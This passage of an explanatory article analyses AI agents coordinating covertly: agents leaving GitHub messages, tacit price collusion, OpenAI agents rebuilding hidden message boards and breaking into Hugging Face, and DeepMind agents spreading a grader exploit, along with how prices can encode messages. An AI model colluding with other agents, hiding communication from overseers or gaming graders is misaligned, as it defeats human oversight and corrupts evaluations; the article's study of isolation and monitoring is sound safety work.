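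But one agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The runs were separate on AISI's machines, but all of them could reach GitHub because AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools. None of the agents broke out of its sandbox. As at OpenAI, some of the tasks were faulty, and in some runs the agent wrongly believed that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

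### Prices that work as messages

Agents may not need to message one another to coordinate. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximize its own profit. In standard theory, sellers in such a game undercut one another until the price falls close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using the public board where they listed them.

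A price list can support collusion. Suppose three sellers buy at 10 and sell at 14, and 90 customers choose the cheapest seller or divide equally if prices are the same. Each seller serves 30 customers and earns 120 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 13 gets all 90 customers and earns 270 that round, but if the others see the new price and match it, each seller earns only 90 from then on. The cut brings in an extra 150 once and costs 30 in every later round, so it loses money if the game lasts more than five further rounds. Sellers that expect their rivals to match a cut therefore have a reason to keep prices high, even if none of them proposes it.

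The experiment is better evidence for what agents do with a private channel than for what they do without one. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they competed hard. Copies of one model might also choose the same price independently. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare prices with costs and hide the listings from some groups.

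Removing the public listings would be difficult in a real market because customers need them. The same problem arises wherever agents share something they need for their work. Anything that one agent can change and another can observe can carry information, whatever its official purpose. A price between 10.00 and 19.99 can take 1,000 values, so it could stand for any of 1,000 messages if both agents knew the code. In the ten-agent coding team, the access table left 42 of the 90 possible channels open. If all ten agents install software from a service where each can leave something for the others to see, all 90 are open, although the table hasn't changed.

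### Enforcing isolation

One response is to enforce isolation in the infrastructure and test whether it holds. OpenAI's experience before the attack supports this. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the same software service since May. One of OpenAI's teams saw some of this activity late that month, and on June 27 staff investigating an alert traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and withdrew the agents' shared login. Within about a day of the evaluations restarting, the agents had a new board on the rebuilt service.

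Clearing the messages and closing one route did not help for long, because the agents could still write to and read from a shared place. Anderson argues that clearing boards may favour the groups of agents that are most persistent and best at hiding. The new board is some evidence of persistence, but it was no better hidden than the old one. The research model had been in training while the first board existed, so its agents may have learned the idea then.

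Tests of isolation also have to check whether agents can communicate using their ordinary permissions. The agents had to exploit unknown flaws to reach the internet, but they could write on the main board with only the ordinary permissions for installing software. The service could therefore have passed a test that looked only for break-ins. A designer could instead give one agent a random word, ask a second agent to discover it, and let both try every tool they have. If the second agent learns the word, the visibility rules don't work, though a failed attempt doesn't rule out a channel.

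None of these incidents was a controlled comparison. Nobody has rerun ExploitGym with a separate software service for each agent to see whether the boards disappear. The argument for isolation is that agents can't use a shared surface if none exists, and this argument is weakest where the work requires a shared surface.

### Providing a permitted channel

The other response is to give agents an official channel that people monitor, so they have less reason to build a hidden one. Clark reports an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematics problems, a public board, private messages and a library of accepted solutions. The instructions forbade cheating. After 57 minutes, when the team had solved 37 problems, one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the agents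 had used it to get the grader to accept solutions to the other 34.

The official channels therefore spread the cheating quickly, but they also let agents object to it. Of the agents, 14% exploited the flaw (some after hesitating), 24% refused and protested, and 62% never noticed it. Several agents reported the flaw through a feedback tool, but nobody was watching it at the time, and agents could not remove a false proof from the library. DeepMind's researchers recommend explicit channels that people and agents can audit, and ways to settle disputes and penalize cheats.

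At OpenAI, by contrast, no agent reported the attack, though some considered reporting it but saw no way to do so. The comparison suggests that agents should at least have a channel to a person who will answer. This conclusion is tentative because the two cases also differed in their models, tasks and instructions. A case study of one team also cannot show whether official channels reduce the use of hidden ones.

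In another Anthropic experiment, agents that had to share a system for running jobs, but had no way to coordinate, flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on common rules might prevent this, but did not report testing the idea.

A permitted channel is most likely to replace a hidden one when agents want something their overseer would allow, such as taking turns on a shared machine. The OpenAI agents mostly wanted to cheat. They might have done so openly on a monitored board, as DeepMind's agents did, which would have given people a chance to step in. An official channel is also unsuitable when agents need to work independently. If a reviewer in the coding team must not see the author's notes, or a test is meant to measure what one agent can do alone, the designer has to close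 the channel and keep checking that it stays closed.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has mostly chosen stronger isolation and closer monitoring, but it considers communication between agents "not inherently problematic" and still trains models to work together through its official tool.

| Problem in July 2026 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Agents shared a service that could carry messages and offered a way to the internet | Isolate, restrict or replace such services, and put independent network controls around both the sandbox and the wider system |
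| Isolation failed in ways that nobody had foreseen | Use its own models to attack the research environment regularly and look for weaknesses |
| No monitor read the agents' reasoning during these tests | Require such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation |
| Staff saw early warnings but let the runs continue | Expect staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false |
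| Agents kept working on impossible tasks | Reward agents for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping |
| Agents followed orders from other agents | Train them to distrust unauthorized instructions |

OpenAI was still making some of these changes when it described them in August 2026. It had already reconfigured its research environments to remove potentially vulnerable shared services, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

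Unlike isolation or an official channel, rewarding agents for stopping addresses the reason they looked for one another. Messages were concentrated on unsolved tasks, which suggests that this approach could prevent many hidden channels, although OpenAI has not reported how well it works. There is more evidence for monitoring. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system with the incident in mind, so the result is weaker evidence of how quickly it would detect a new kind of channel.
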